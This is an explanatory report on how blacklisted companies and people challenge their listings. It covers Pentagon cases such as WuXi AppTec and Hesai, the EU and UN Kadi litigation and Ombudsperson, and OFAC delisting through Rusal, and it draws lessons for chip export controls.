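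The appeals court held, however, that the trial judge had erred in upholding the finding that DJI contributed to the defence industrial base. Officials had devoted a section of their report to the evidence for this finding but blacked out every word except the heading, so nobody outside the government knew their reasons. The trial judge had relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court said that judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave.

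The appeals court therefore affirmed the ruling in part, reversed it in part and sent the case back. The trial judge may read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. Because both sides had agreed that contribution was a separate requirement, the court assumed this without deciding it, and a later panel could still disagree with Friedman on that point. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. Since the appeal began, the Pentagon has given new reasons for listing DJI, including "Single Champion" status and an affiliation with China's paramilitary police, which no court has yet reviewed.

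### The right to reply before listing

The same appeals court ruled on Hesai's case four days later. Judge Garcia wrote both opinions, yet DJI lost its due process claim and Hesai won. A company whose reputation has been damaged by the government has a constitutional right to due process only if it can also show that the government took away a legal right or largely shut it out of its line of business. DJI argued only the second, which is hard to show for a company with about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market.

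Hesai pointed instead to the laws that automatically make listed companies ineligible for certain government contracts and funds. The D.C. Circuit found this sufficient in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), even though Hesai had not named a contract it wanted. Garcia drew on a 1971 case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court had not asked whether she intended to buy any.

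The Pentagon must therefore show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply, at least in writing, before making a final decision. The court took these requirements from earlier cases about Iranian opposition groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organisations. The Pentagon can keep classified evidence secret and does not have to give the company a hearing in person.

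The government's main objection to warning companies was that they might hide their ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new companies or concealing their owners. The court accepted that the government may sometimes act first and hear objections afterwards, as when it seized a yacht whose owners could have sailed it away. But officials must give specific reasons for expecting evasion. They had given none for Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew of the Pentagon's interest because it was on the list at the time.

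That answer leaves the government more room to act without warning in chip controls, because a warned company could stockpile chips. If courts applied the same rule, the government would still have to explain why a particular buyer was likely to stockpile. A buyer with no presence in the United States might have no constitutional rights to invoke.

The government also argued that its mistake was harmless because Hesai had not shown what it would have said in response. Friedman had accepted this argument, but the appeals court said nobody could assume a response would have made no difference, particularly since the October 2024 decision relied on grounds and evidence missing from the January one. The appeals court did not rule on whether the evidence was sufficient.

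Hesai won but got little immediate relief. The court ordered a new procedure but left the October 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon carries it out, as the court had done for the Iranian groups. The Pentagon had in any case listed Hesai again in June 2026. The court said officials might have repeated the same failure then, so other companies listed that month can argue that they should see the evidence against them.

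### WuXi AppTec and the misread sources

The Pentagon's June 2026 list, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), added 65 companies and removed 10, bringing the total to 188, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The additions included Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and WuXi AppTec, which develops, tests and makes drugs for pharmaceutical companies.

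WuXi AppTec tried for nearly two years to stay off the list. It briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024 and answered their written questions, and the January 2025 list did not include it. It met them again in November 2025, unaware that the deputy secretary of defense had written to Congress a month earlier that it should be listed. In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list that named the company, then withdrew the list about an hour later. On 8 June WuXi sent the Pentagon another rebuttal. A few hours later the Pentagon published the final list, with the same one-sentence justification for including WuXi as in the February version.

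The company sued three days later and, during the case, saw parts of the internal report the Pentagon had relied on. The report did not use the contributor test. It gave three grounds under the ownership and affiliation provisions: indirect ownership by a state body that manages government shareholdings, indirect ties to China's defence science agency, and indirect ties to China's army. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia checked the report's sources and found that none of them supported it.

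The ownership finding rested on a misread percentage. Officials wrote that an investment fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec, but their sources reported that the fund had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. By the company's calculation, the holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of its equity, while a real 5.32 percent stake would have cost more than 40 times everything the fund owned. Officials also cited an "undisclosed investment", but the article they relied on described the same shares, and Boasberg called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong".

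The other two grounds rested on a table of drug studies that China's science ministry had approved. According to the Pentagon's report, a WuXi subsidiary had received approval to carry out studies in partnership with universities under the defence science agency, and one study with a military hospital. But the table's applicants were mostly international drug companies, such as Novo Nordisk for the study at the military hospital. WuXi and its subsidiaries appeared only in a column headed "Third-Party Laboratory". Boasberg noted that the University of Michigan was the applicant for a study at a hospital belonging to one of these universities, and wrote that the report's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

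The judge did not decide whether laboratory work of this kind could ever amount to a "close" association. The Pentagon had to answer that question first, and its report had not examined WuXi's actual relationship with the universities. He doubted that the law recognises "indirect" affiliation but did not decide the point, because the Pentagon's reasoning failed either way. He also left WuXi's due process claim undecided.

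On 7 August Boasberg ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the listing while the case continued. Customers had already cancelled contracts or moved their projects to competitors, and WuXi could not recover the losses from the government, which is generally immune from such claims. Those customers were unlikely to return even if WuXi was removed from the list, because moving a drug programme to a new supplier can require new tests and further submissions to regulators. Any remedy that comes after a listing has this weakness, since cancelling the entry does not restore lost customers.

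WuXi AppTec met with officials twice but could not correct their mistake about the fund because it did not know they had made it. An advance copy of the unclassified evidence, which the appeals court required in Hesai's case 11 days later, would probably have exposed the error within a day. The June notice gives listed companies a formal way to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, as FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026) explains, but customers will already have seen the list by then.

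The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec on 9 November, three months after the injunction. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reported that the official notice cited the court's order and was "without prejudice" to listing the company again. So the Pentagon complied with the order without conceding that the company had no military ties.

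WuXi AppTec may still face another restriction. The BIOSECURE Act requires the White House budget office to name "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, and federal agencies will not be able to buy from them. Boasberg described a place on the 1260H List as a precondition for being named, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in *BIOSECURE Act Update* that the budget office could name WuXi AppTec by a separate route.

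### Alibaba's lobbyists

Alibaba, which runs online shops and cloud computing services and develops AI models, sued the Pentagon in June 2026. It denies any military ties and wants the court to remove it from the list. A court granted it a reprieve in early July (Dent 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*) and a preliminary injunction on 26 October, but neither took the company off the list.

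The October injunction concerns a law that bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed company. If a lobbying firm kept Alibaba as a client, its other clients could therefore lose their defence contracts. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reported that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms had rushed to cut ties with Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies.

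A federal judge in northern California barred the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to a company because it does business with firms that lobby for Alibaba. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported that the order also protects a company whose parent or subsidiaries do business with those firms. The Pentagon still cannot buy from Alibaba itself. The court will decide separately whether Alibaba belongs on the list, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). A Morningstar analyst quoted in that article called the injunction "a symbolic and procedural win".

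The analyst was thinking mainly of Alibaba's finances, since the company does little business in the United States. The order matters more for due process, because lobbyists know whom to approach in the government and can help a company argue for its removal from the list. A law that drives them away weakens the company's ability to contest its listing. Two BYD subsidiaries sued over the same law in September, arguing that it violates their right to free speech.

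### What a win in court proves

A court that rules for a listed company may have found that the company is harmless, that the evidence was too weak or that the procedure was unfair. Companies and their supporters often treat any win as proof of innocence. The Global Times article on WuXi AppTec, for example, cited experts who thought the ruling showed that Washington's national security claims in general lack a factual basis.

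No court in these cases has found a company harmless. Contreras came closest when he concluded that Xiaomi was not affiliated with the Chinese military or a ministry, but his ruling was preliminary and used a definition that Congress has since replaced. Boasberg found that the Pentagon had misread its sources on WuXi AppTec, but said he had not found the company free of any "conceivable security concern". He said the Pentagon could list it again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the test.

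Hesai won its appeal because the procedure was unfair. The appeals court did not consider the evidence for putting Hesai on the list, and the lower court, whose judgment it reversed, is the only one to have examined that evidence and found it sufficient. In DJI's case, the Pentagon convinced the court that the company was receiving state help, but the case will remain unresolved until a judge has read the classified pages on DJI's contribution to the defence industry.

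These rulings therefore confirm few false positives. On the evidence presented, Xiaomi did not meet the test that applied in 2021. WuXi AppTec may not meet the current test, but the Pentagon could still find better evidence. Winning an appeal does not make Hesai or DJI a false positive.

Losing in court also does not prove that a company is dangerous. Friedman found that Hesai met one part of the definition because of where it had premises, and that DJI met another because of a status it shared with more than 1,600 others. Officials can apply such tests correctly and still list companies that pose little threat. Judges can do little about that because Congress wrote the tests.

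### How closely judges should look

The government has good reasons to ask courts for deference. Chinese companies' ties to the state can be informal and hard to trace, and officials with access to intelligence are better placed than judges to assess them. Waiting for conclusive proof could leave companies that do supply China's military in the Pentagon's supply chain, and a judge who overrules the officials bears no responsibility if the company later turns out to be a military supplier. In WuXi AppTec's case, the government also argued that the public has a particularly strong interest in enforcing a listing because it expresses the combined judgement of Congress and the executive.

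Boasberg accepted that review in this field should be "extremely deferential", but he pointed out that Congress had defined which companies qualify and required a published justification for listing them, so it also wanted the list to be accurate. Suspending one faulty entry also left the Pentagon free to maintain the rest.

The errors in the Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec cases had little to do with military expertise. Officials don't need intelligence reports to distinguish a share of a fund from a share of a company, and the government did not claim in either case that secret evidence supplied the missing support. The argument for deference is much stronger when officials have described a company's ties correctly and the dispute is about how dangerous those ties are. Judges could reasonably check the facts closely and leave the assessment of danger to the Pentagon.

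Courts can catch such errors without a stricter legal standard. Both judges did so under a deferential one, because they could compare what officials had written with the documents that officials had read. DJI's case is harder, since its lawyers cannot answer evidence that is redacted, and the trial judge upheld the finding without reading the redacted text. A judge who does read it still hears only the government's account. Letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified pages would give DJI some chance to challenge that account, and the appeals court has left the trial judge free to consider this step.

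Closer review also has a practical limit, because the Pentagon can respond to a lawsuit by writing a better report. In 2024, while Hesai's first case was still before the court, the Pentagon replaced its one ground for listing the company with four. New evidence makes the list more accurate if it is sound, but officials can also settle on the result first and then search for reasons, in which case the company has paid to sue and received only a longer explanation. A court that reviews only the final report will often struggle to tell which happened.

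## Kadi: delisting under United Nations and European Union sanctions

The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after copying his name from a United Nations list. Because it had copied the name, it had no written report that a judge could compare with its sources, unlike the Pentagon in the WuXi AppTec case. Kadi's dispute with the EU lasted almost twelve years. It changed the EU's obligations to the people it lists and put pressure on the UN to give them a better way to get off the list.

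### Seven years without reasons

On 12 October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, designated Kadi as a terrorist. Five days later, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee added him to its list of people and organisations associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaeda and the Taliban. All UN members had to freeze the assets of anyone on that list. Two days after that, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, added Kadi to the EU's own list, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounted in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013). The Commission had seen no evidence for the accusation when it listed him.

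Kadi sued in December 2001. The General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected his claim in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision, so judges could not check the facts behind the freeze and could test it only against the few rules of international law that no state may depart from.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. According to the court's press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008), the EU did not have to warn Kadi or hear him before it first listed him, because a freeze works only if it comes as a surprise. But it had to give him its reasons when it listed him or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and go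 to court. It had still not given him its reasons nearly seven years after listing him.

The court let the freeze continue for up to three months while the EU corrected its procedure. If the freeze had ended at once, Kadi could have moved his assets out of reach, and the judges thought the sanctions might still be justified.

The Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to Kadi on 22 October 2008, giving him 19 days to reply. He disputed every allegation, asked to see the evidence, and pointed out that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him. On 28 November the Commission kept him on the list through a new measure backdated to May 2002, and it answered his comments ten days later.

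Kadi sued again, and the General Court ruled in his favour in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and the United Kingdom appealed, and 13 other governments supported them.

### The five allegations

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013 and set out the EU's duties. The EU authority must give a listed person its reasons, let the person reply, and examine the reply carefully and impartially. If the person then sues, the judges will uphold the listing as long as at least one reason is detailed and specific, is supported by evidence, and would justify the listing by itself, even if all the other reasons fail. The authority has to prove that its reasons are well founded, so the listed person does not have to disprove them.

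The authority must show the judges its evidence even when that evidence is secret. The judges decide whether there is good cause to keep it from the listed person, and they can consider giving the person a summary instead. If the person cannot answer a piece of secret evidence, the judges may give it less weight.

The UN summary made five allegations against Kadi, which the court examined one by one.

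| Allegation | Specific enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| He helped to found and direct the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity allegedly linked to Al-Qaeda | Yes | The EU produced no evidence of the link |
| In 1992 he hired a man with alleged ties to bin Laden to run the charity's European offices | Yes | The information was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 |
| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | The court had no means of testing whether the statement was accurate |
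| He was a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where planning for an attack may have taken place | Yes | The EU produced no evidence of the planning |
| Several of his Albanian companies passed money to extremists or let them control funds | No | The summary did not identify the companies, the dates or the extremists |

The General Court had found the summary as a whole too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed about four of the five allegations, including the one about the bank. It held that an authority may base a listing on a suspicion if it can show that the suspicion is justified.

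The Commission could not show this, because it had received nothing from the UN except the summary. The court did not blame the Commission for failing to hand over evidence it had never had. But the court would not accept an allegation as true merely because a UN committee had made it, when Kadi had answered in detail and with documents. For example, he had produced papers to show that the charity had ceased operating by 1998, three years before it allegedly joined Al-Qaeda.

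The court concluded only that the authority in front of it had not supported its own decision, much like Judge Boasberg's conclusion on WuXi AppTec. The judgment does not establish that Kadi was innocent, and the United States or the UN committee may have had evidence that the EU never saw. Esquel could not obtain even this limited kind of ruling on its Entity List entry.

The court thought that the information about the 1992 hiring might have been enough to list Kadi in 2002, but that it could not justify keeping him on the list in 2008 without something more. The court did not set a fixed age limit for evidence, an idea BIS had also rejected in 2008, but it treated the passage of time as something an authority has to take into account.

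Kadi was already off both lists by the time of the judgment. The UN committee removed him on 5 October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012), and the European Commission followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 933/2012*, dated 11 October. The UN announcement gave no reason, but it recorded that the committee had completed a review of his entry in October 2009. He stayed on the list for three more years after that review, and in the meantime he petitioned a new official, the Ombudsperson.

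### The Ombudsperson's procedure

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment. The Ombudsperson examines requests for removal from a single UN list, which now covers Islamic State and Al-Qaeda.

The first stage, gathering information, normally takes up to four months. The Ombudsperson asks the government that proposed the listing, the petitioner's countries of nationality and residence, and the members of the UN committee for information and, if possible, documents. Governments do not always answer, and in the three cases that ended between September 2024 and March 2025, one government sent nothing, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025). Much of the relevant material is classified, and by then the office had 22 agreements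 or arrangements with governments for access to it.

The Ombudsperson then spends about two months in dialogue with the petitioner and can check the petitioner's answers against information from governments. The dialogue usually includes an interview. Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson at the time of the report, travelled to one petitioner's country to interview him. In another case he spoke to a relative and a lawyer because security concerns ruled out direct contact. In a third, the UN lacked the cash for the trip, and the committee had to extend the dialogue by two months.

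The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report ending with a recommendation and presents it to the committee. Governments that supplied information receive a copy and can attend the presentation, but the public never sees the report. One government has suggested publishing it once a petitioner is off the list, and Malanjum raised the idea with the committee's chair.

In 2009 the Security Council left the final decision on delisting to the committee. Because the committee works by consensus, a single member could keep a name on the list. Resolution 1989 reversed this in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them or one member has the question referred to the Security Council. The sanctions stay in place if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name.

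The Entity List has the opposite rule, since one agency can block a removal. Under the UN rule, one government cannot keep a name on the list from within the committee. It must take the dispute to the Security Council and defend its position there. The Council is still a political body, and a permanent member could use its veto to stop a removal.

In 2013, the Court of Justice said that, despite the improved procedure, the UN still did not guarantee listed people effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson depends on governments for information and on the UN for money. The Ombudsperson can recommend an outcome but cannot declare that a listing was unlawful. As Ombudsperson, Malanjum pressed governments to make the office more independent. In March 2025 he submitted his resignation, effective in October.

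### Petitions and errors

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole procedure, granting 72 petitions and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list, and the committee deleted one more entry because it duplicated another under a different name. Individuals filed 104 of the 112 petitions, and in 64 cases the petitioner had a lawyer.

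About 69 percent of the decided petitions therefore succeeded, but the rate has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had earlier reported 65 granted and 23 refused, a success rate of 74 percent. Subtracting those figures from the later ones leaves 17 decisions, of which petitioners won only seven. People with the weakest entries against them, perhaps dating from the hurried months after September 2001, may have petitioned first, but 17 cases are too few to tell.

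These figures cover only people who chose to petition, so they do not show that two-thirds of all the names on the list are mistakes. A person with a strong case has more reason to petition than an active member of Al-Qaeda. Other people may have a strong case but not know that the procedure exists. Malanjum discussed with several governments how they might tell their listed citizens about it.

Suppose a list has 300 names, 30 of those people petition, and 20 succeed. Two-thirds of the petitions have succeeded, but nobody has examined the other 270 names. With that success rate, the list's error rate could be anywhere from 7 percent, if all 270 are correct, to 97 percent, if all are wrong.

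Even the 20 successful petitions might not all involve mistaken listings. The Ombudsperson considers whether the information supports a listing today, so someone who once supported Al-Qaeda but has since broken with it can succeed. Moloney's proposal that BIS publish the number of removal requests it grants and refuses would have the same problem. The figures would be useful for showing how the committee treats petitioners, but estimating errors across the whole Entity List would require an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of entries, including those that nobody has contested.

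### The focal point for other UN lists

People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot go to the Ombudsperson. They apply to the "focal point for delisting", which the Security Council set up under a resolution of December 2006. The growth in the number of UN sanctions programmes in the 1990s had brought complaints that the procedures were inconsistent and opaque and offered no redress, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024).

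As originally designed, the focal point passed each delisting request to the governments concerned and then to the relevant committee, and told the petitioner the result. It did not investigate the allegations or recommend an outcome, and a request failed if no committee member took it up. Kadi could have used the focal point from March 2007, when it opened, but it would have given him no independent assessment of the case against him.

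On 19 July 2024 the Security Council voted unanimously to strengthen the Focal Point for Delisting (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting to Receive Requests*, 2024). The American representative said that the text had taken four months to negotiate and that the Council had last acted on delisting procedures 18 years earlier, according to the meeting record (UN Security Council, *General issues relating to sanctions*, 2024). The representative was apparently not counting the Office of the Ombudsperson, which the Council had created and strengthened in the intervening years for a single list.

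The resolution's new procedure applies only once the Secretary-General has appointed a new focal point, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. The Ombudsperson still handles requests for removal from the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda list. Two people with equally weak evidence against them can therefore have very different prospects of removal, depending on which UN list they are on.

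### Renewal and court review in the EU

The EU also imposes sanctions that the UN has not ordered, including those on Russian businesspeople since 2022. Sanctions of this kind accounted for most of the challenges in the General Court by 2013, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Judicial review of EU sanctions* (2014). Applicants filed 93 cases in 2011, 59 in 2012 and 41 in 2013, and 107 were pending at the end of 2013.

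Each entry comes with a statement of reasons, which must give "individual, specific and concrete" grounds for listing that person. Failure to give such grounds is among the most common complaints in court, according to the *Report on Limitations of EU Restrictive Measures* (2024). The General Court hears challenges to listings, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

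EU listings also expire unless the Council renews them, which it does every six months for the individual sanctions over Ukraine. At renewal, the EU no longer needs to act without warning, because a listed person who learns of new evidence cannot hide assets that are already frozen. The 2013 Kadi judgment therefore requires the EU to disclose its reasons and hear the person before it decides to keep a name on the list, but not before a first listing. The American appeals court used similar reasoning in Hesai's case when it noted that the company already knew of the Pentagon's interest.

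Frequent renewal has a drawback for the listed person, because each renewal is a new legal decision and someone who defeats the first may have to challenge the next. LexBlog describes two applicants who sued again in the General Court after the Council renewed sanctions dating back to the suppression of protests in Kyiv in early 2014.

Applicants have often won in court. The fullest study of the outcomes, *Foreign Affairs in Court* (Chachko, 2019), covers court decisions on 204 individual sanctions under the EU's Iran and Syria programmes. The courts struck down 73 percent of the sanctions on due process grounds in cases brought by first-time applicants. The Council then reimposed most of these, and about two-thirds of the sanctions survived in the end.

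Chachko sees this as a sign that the system works. When a court annuls a listing for poor procedure, the Council has to decide whether the listing matters enough to build a proper case for it. It drops excessive listings, keeps those it considers essential, and has a reason to prepare the next one more carefully. Judges do not have to decide who is dangerous. In Chachko's view, procedural review improved accountability without preventing the EU from pursuing its policy.

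The evidence for this is fairly good, but it leaves open whether the final list was accurate. Relisting someone shows that the Council wanted that person on the list and could defend the listing, but it may have wanted to keep a harmless person for political reasons. It may also have dropped a dangerous person because the only evidence was secret and a member government would not share it. As with the Ombudsperson's petitioners, the sample is self-selected, since it includes only people who chose to sue. Chachko says the data do not allow a definitive conclusion about whether such review is desirable.

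Similar disputes over relisting have arisen in the Russia cases. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Council's listing of the Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, finding that the Council had not justified describing him as a material or financial supporter of the Russian government. The ruling came days before the next renewal of the sanctions, as Euronews reported in *EU court annulled Council’s Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover* (2025). His lawyers said his listing had been annulled three times and warned that relisting him on "essentially the same record" would raise serious concerns about the rule of law.

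Their complaint points to a difference between two kinds of relisting. A second listing corrects the first if the Council finds better evidence or relies on a different legal ground that fits the facts. But if the Council just rewords its old case, the person stays under sanctions despite winning in court. The bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman won annulments in 2024, which their law firm, Gherson LLP, attributed to inaccurate and wholly insufficient material. But the judgments concerned the measures that first listed them, and both men stayed on the list under later measures.

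The General Court does not find for every applicant. In June 2025 it dismissed a challenge by German Khan, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses appeal of Russian businessman challenging his inclusion among…* The Council had accused Khan, a long-standing business partner of the two men, of supporting Russian decision-makers.

### What chip controls could borrow

A mistaken delisting is harder to reverse for chips than for money. If an EU court releases someone's money and the Council later finds better evidence, the Council can freeze whatever is left. If BIS takes a diverter off the Entity List and then relists it, the new entry stops further deliveries but does not bring back the chips that suppliers shipped in between, which can go on training models for years. The case for leaving restrictions in force during a review is therefore stronger for chips than for bank accounts.

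The risk is smaller for Chinese companies, because suppliers need a licence to sell them the most advanced chips even when they are not listed. It is greatest for companies based elsewhere, such as a trading firm in a country that suppliers can ship to without a licence once the listing ends.

Of the requirements in Kadi, giving specific reasons would be the easiest to adopt for chip restrictions, since BIS could publish the reasons once the restrictions apply. The fifth allegation against Kadi offers a usable test, under which an accusation about companies, payments and extremists is too vague if it identifies none of them and gives no dates. BIS's notice about Arrow would probably have failed this test, because it did not say which company had handled which parts or when.

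Requiring renewal would help too. An Entity List entry has no expiry date, so BIS never has to justify keeping it. If entries lapsed after, say, two years unless the End-User Review Committee renewed them, BIS would have to tell each company its current reasons and consider a reply. The restrictions would apply throughout, which removes the usual objection to giving notice. The EU's six-month interval would be too short for a committee with few staff and a long list, and would encourage it to renew entries without reading them. If an entry lapsed by oversight, suppliers could ship at once, so an entry should perhaps continue for a fixed period if BIS misses the deadline.

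American officials could object that the EU's standards were built for asset freezes, which are harsher than a listing on the Entity List. The Court of Justice justified close review partly because of a long freeze's effects on a person's work, family life and reputation, whereas a company on the Entity List keeps its money and can still trade in many goods. This is a reasonable argument against copying all of EU procedure, especially a right to have judges test all the evidence, but a poor one against telling a company what it is supposed to have done.

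Courts could borrow the three-month delay in the first Kadi judgment. An immediate injunction suited the WuXi AppTec case because the Pentagon could later stop buying from the company again. In a chip case, a judge who finds the procedure defective could leave the entry in place for a short, fixed time while BIS corrects the procedure, and let the entry lapse if BIS fails. The appeals court left Hesai's listing in force without such a deadline, which matters because a wrongly listed company loses customers for as long as the correction takes.

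The Ombudsperson's default rule is harder to transfer. It would make removal automatic unless all the agencies agreed to keep the name, which is dangerous if the reviewer has missed something and the buyer can take delivery within weeks. The UN procedure partly addresses this risk because sanctions stay in force during the investigation and for 60 days afterward, and any member can refer the dispute to a higher body. The senior bodies that already hear agencies' appeals over the Entity List could take on that role. At present, an agency can keep a company on the list just by voting no. Under this procedure, an agency that wanted to do so against an independent recommendation would have to persuade one of those bodies before the 60 days ran out.

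## Rusal and mistaken name matches: delisting by the US Treasury

OFAC, the US Treasury office that designated Kadi in 2001, decides removal requests itself, without an outside reviewer like the UN Ombudsperson. A mistaken listing on its SDN List, which freezes assets, can do more damage than one on the Entity List. But OFAC's rules explicitly allow for the possibility that a listing was wrong from the start, and a company can challenge a refusal in court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

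### The removal petition

Section 501.807 of the sanctions regulations (eCFR) allows a listed person or company to argue that the sanction has an "insufficient basis" or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* explains the difference. A petitioner claiming an insufficient basis must show that there were no grounds for the sanction when OFAC imposed it, for example because OFAC mistook the petitioner for someone else. One claiming a change in circumstances must show what has changed since, such as a resignation or an end to the offending activity. BIS's test for removal from the Entity List has no separate ground for error.

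A company that claims it was listed in error needs evidence that existed before the listing. This is easier for a company with old share registers or sales records than for one that had no reason to document something it did not do. If OFAC relied on several legal grounds, the company must rebut all of them in its petition.

According to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*, OFAC aims to check within seven to ten business days that a petition is complete, and then reinvestigates the case. It may send several questionnaires, typically the first within 90 days, and a petitioner who misses a deadline for answering can lose the case. The regulation requires OFAC to issue a written decision but sets no deadline for it, whereas BIS's committee has a nominal 30-day deadline.

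In June 2026 OFAC (2026) opened an online portal that collects basic information at the start, because repeated rounds of questions were delaying decisions. Petitioners can also use it to request a "courtesy document" on the unclassified information behind a listing. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026), notes that the legal standards and petitioners' burden of proof have not changed.

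OFAC estimates in the Federal Register (2025) that about 300 people and companies petition it each year. One commenter on the portal asked OFAC to publish statistics on outcomes and workload. In *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, OFAC replied that it could not accommodate every suggestion, and it did not list statistics among the changes it had made.

The evidence on waiting times therefore comes mostly from lawsuits. Kamaluddin Nabizada, whom OFAC listed for helping to sell Iranian oil, waited 17 months before OFAC refused to delist him. An Iranian former tanker captain alleged a delay of nearly four years, as McLoone (2026) reported in *Iranian Captain Sues OFAC Over Delay In Blacklist Removal*. People who sue have probably waited longer than most, so these cases are a poor guide to the usual wait. A suit over delay has limited value to the petitioner because the court dismisses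 the claim as moot once OFAC decides, even if OFAC refuses the petition.

A refused petitioner can try again, but OFAC's *FAQ 1261* (2026) warns that the new petition needs new arguments or evidence. OFAC also removes names on its own initiative. In July 2026 it removed 84, including dead people, defunct companies and targets it had listed more than 20 years earlier, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. The Treasury said these names were no longer priorities. It did not say the original listings were wrong, so the number of removals is a poor guide to the number of errors.

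### Reasons and secret evidence

American courts have required OFAC to explain its decisions to the parties it lists. Allen's *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* discusses a 2012 appeal by Al Haramain, an Oregon-based charity, in which the court held that OFAC must give adequate reasons in good time, even if the charity guesses them correctly. In another charity's case, a court held that the notice must let the listed party understand the allegations well enough to respond meaningfully.

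These requirements do not cover classified information. OFAC must normally disclose the unclassified parts of its file, but it can show the classified parts to the judge alone. In limited circumstances, it may provide an unclassified summary of who did what, when and where.

Judge Amir Ali applied these rules in *Nabizada v. Blinken* (August 2026). OFAC had listed Nabizada in May 2022 for supporting the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its press release linked him to oil sales, a company he had once managed and a corruption scheme at Kabul Bank. Nabizada could not see the classified evidence, so he responded to the press release. When OFAC refused his petition, it explained that it had relied on the oil sales and that the company and the bank had played no part in its decision.

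Ali upheld the listing after reading the secret file. He held that OFAC's original decision, its refusal of the petition and the unclassified parts of its file had together given Nabizada enough notice. He also found that the alleged errors in the press release did not matter, because OFAC had not based its decisions on those statements. That is reasonable as a view of the legal basis, but Nabizada had spent part of his only petition rebutting claims that OFAC later called irrelevant, and he never learned the details of the oil sales he was accused of arranging. A judge reading the file alone may miss errors that the listed party might see at once, such as a source confusing two companies or misdating a contract.

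Foreign companies are in an even weaker position, because they cannot rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process without a sufficient connection to the United States, such as property or a presence there. Allen counted only 158 parties with a US address among more than 20,000 that OFAC had listed since 1994. Judges often avoid deciding whether a foreign plaintiff has constitutional rights and find, as Ali did, that OFAC's procedure would have been adequate either way.

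A foreign company without constitutional rights can still use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge its place on the SDN List, but not on the Entity List, as Esquel discovered. A chip buyer in Singapore or Dubai with no ties to the United States could therefore be unable to challenge BIS's evidence under either the Act or the Constitution.

Even where the Act applies, few challengers should expect to win. Courts still defer to OFAC's national security findings after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026), an analysis of an appeals court ruling on Russia's metals and mining sector.

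### Rusal and En+

The best-known removal from the SDN List is that of Rusal, an aluminium producer that won its release by changing its ownership and board. OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska on 6 April 2018, together with several companies. It listed the holding company En+ because Deripaska owned or controlled it, and Rusal and the power company EuroSibEnergo because En+ owned or controlled them (Hansson 2019). OFAC listed these three companies because of their owner rather than their own conduct.

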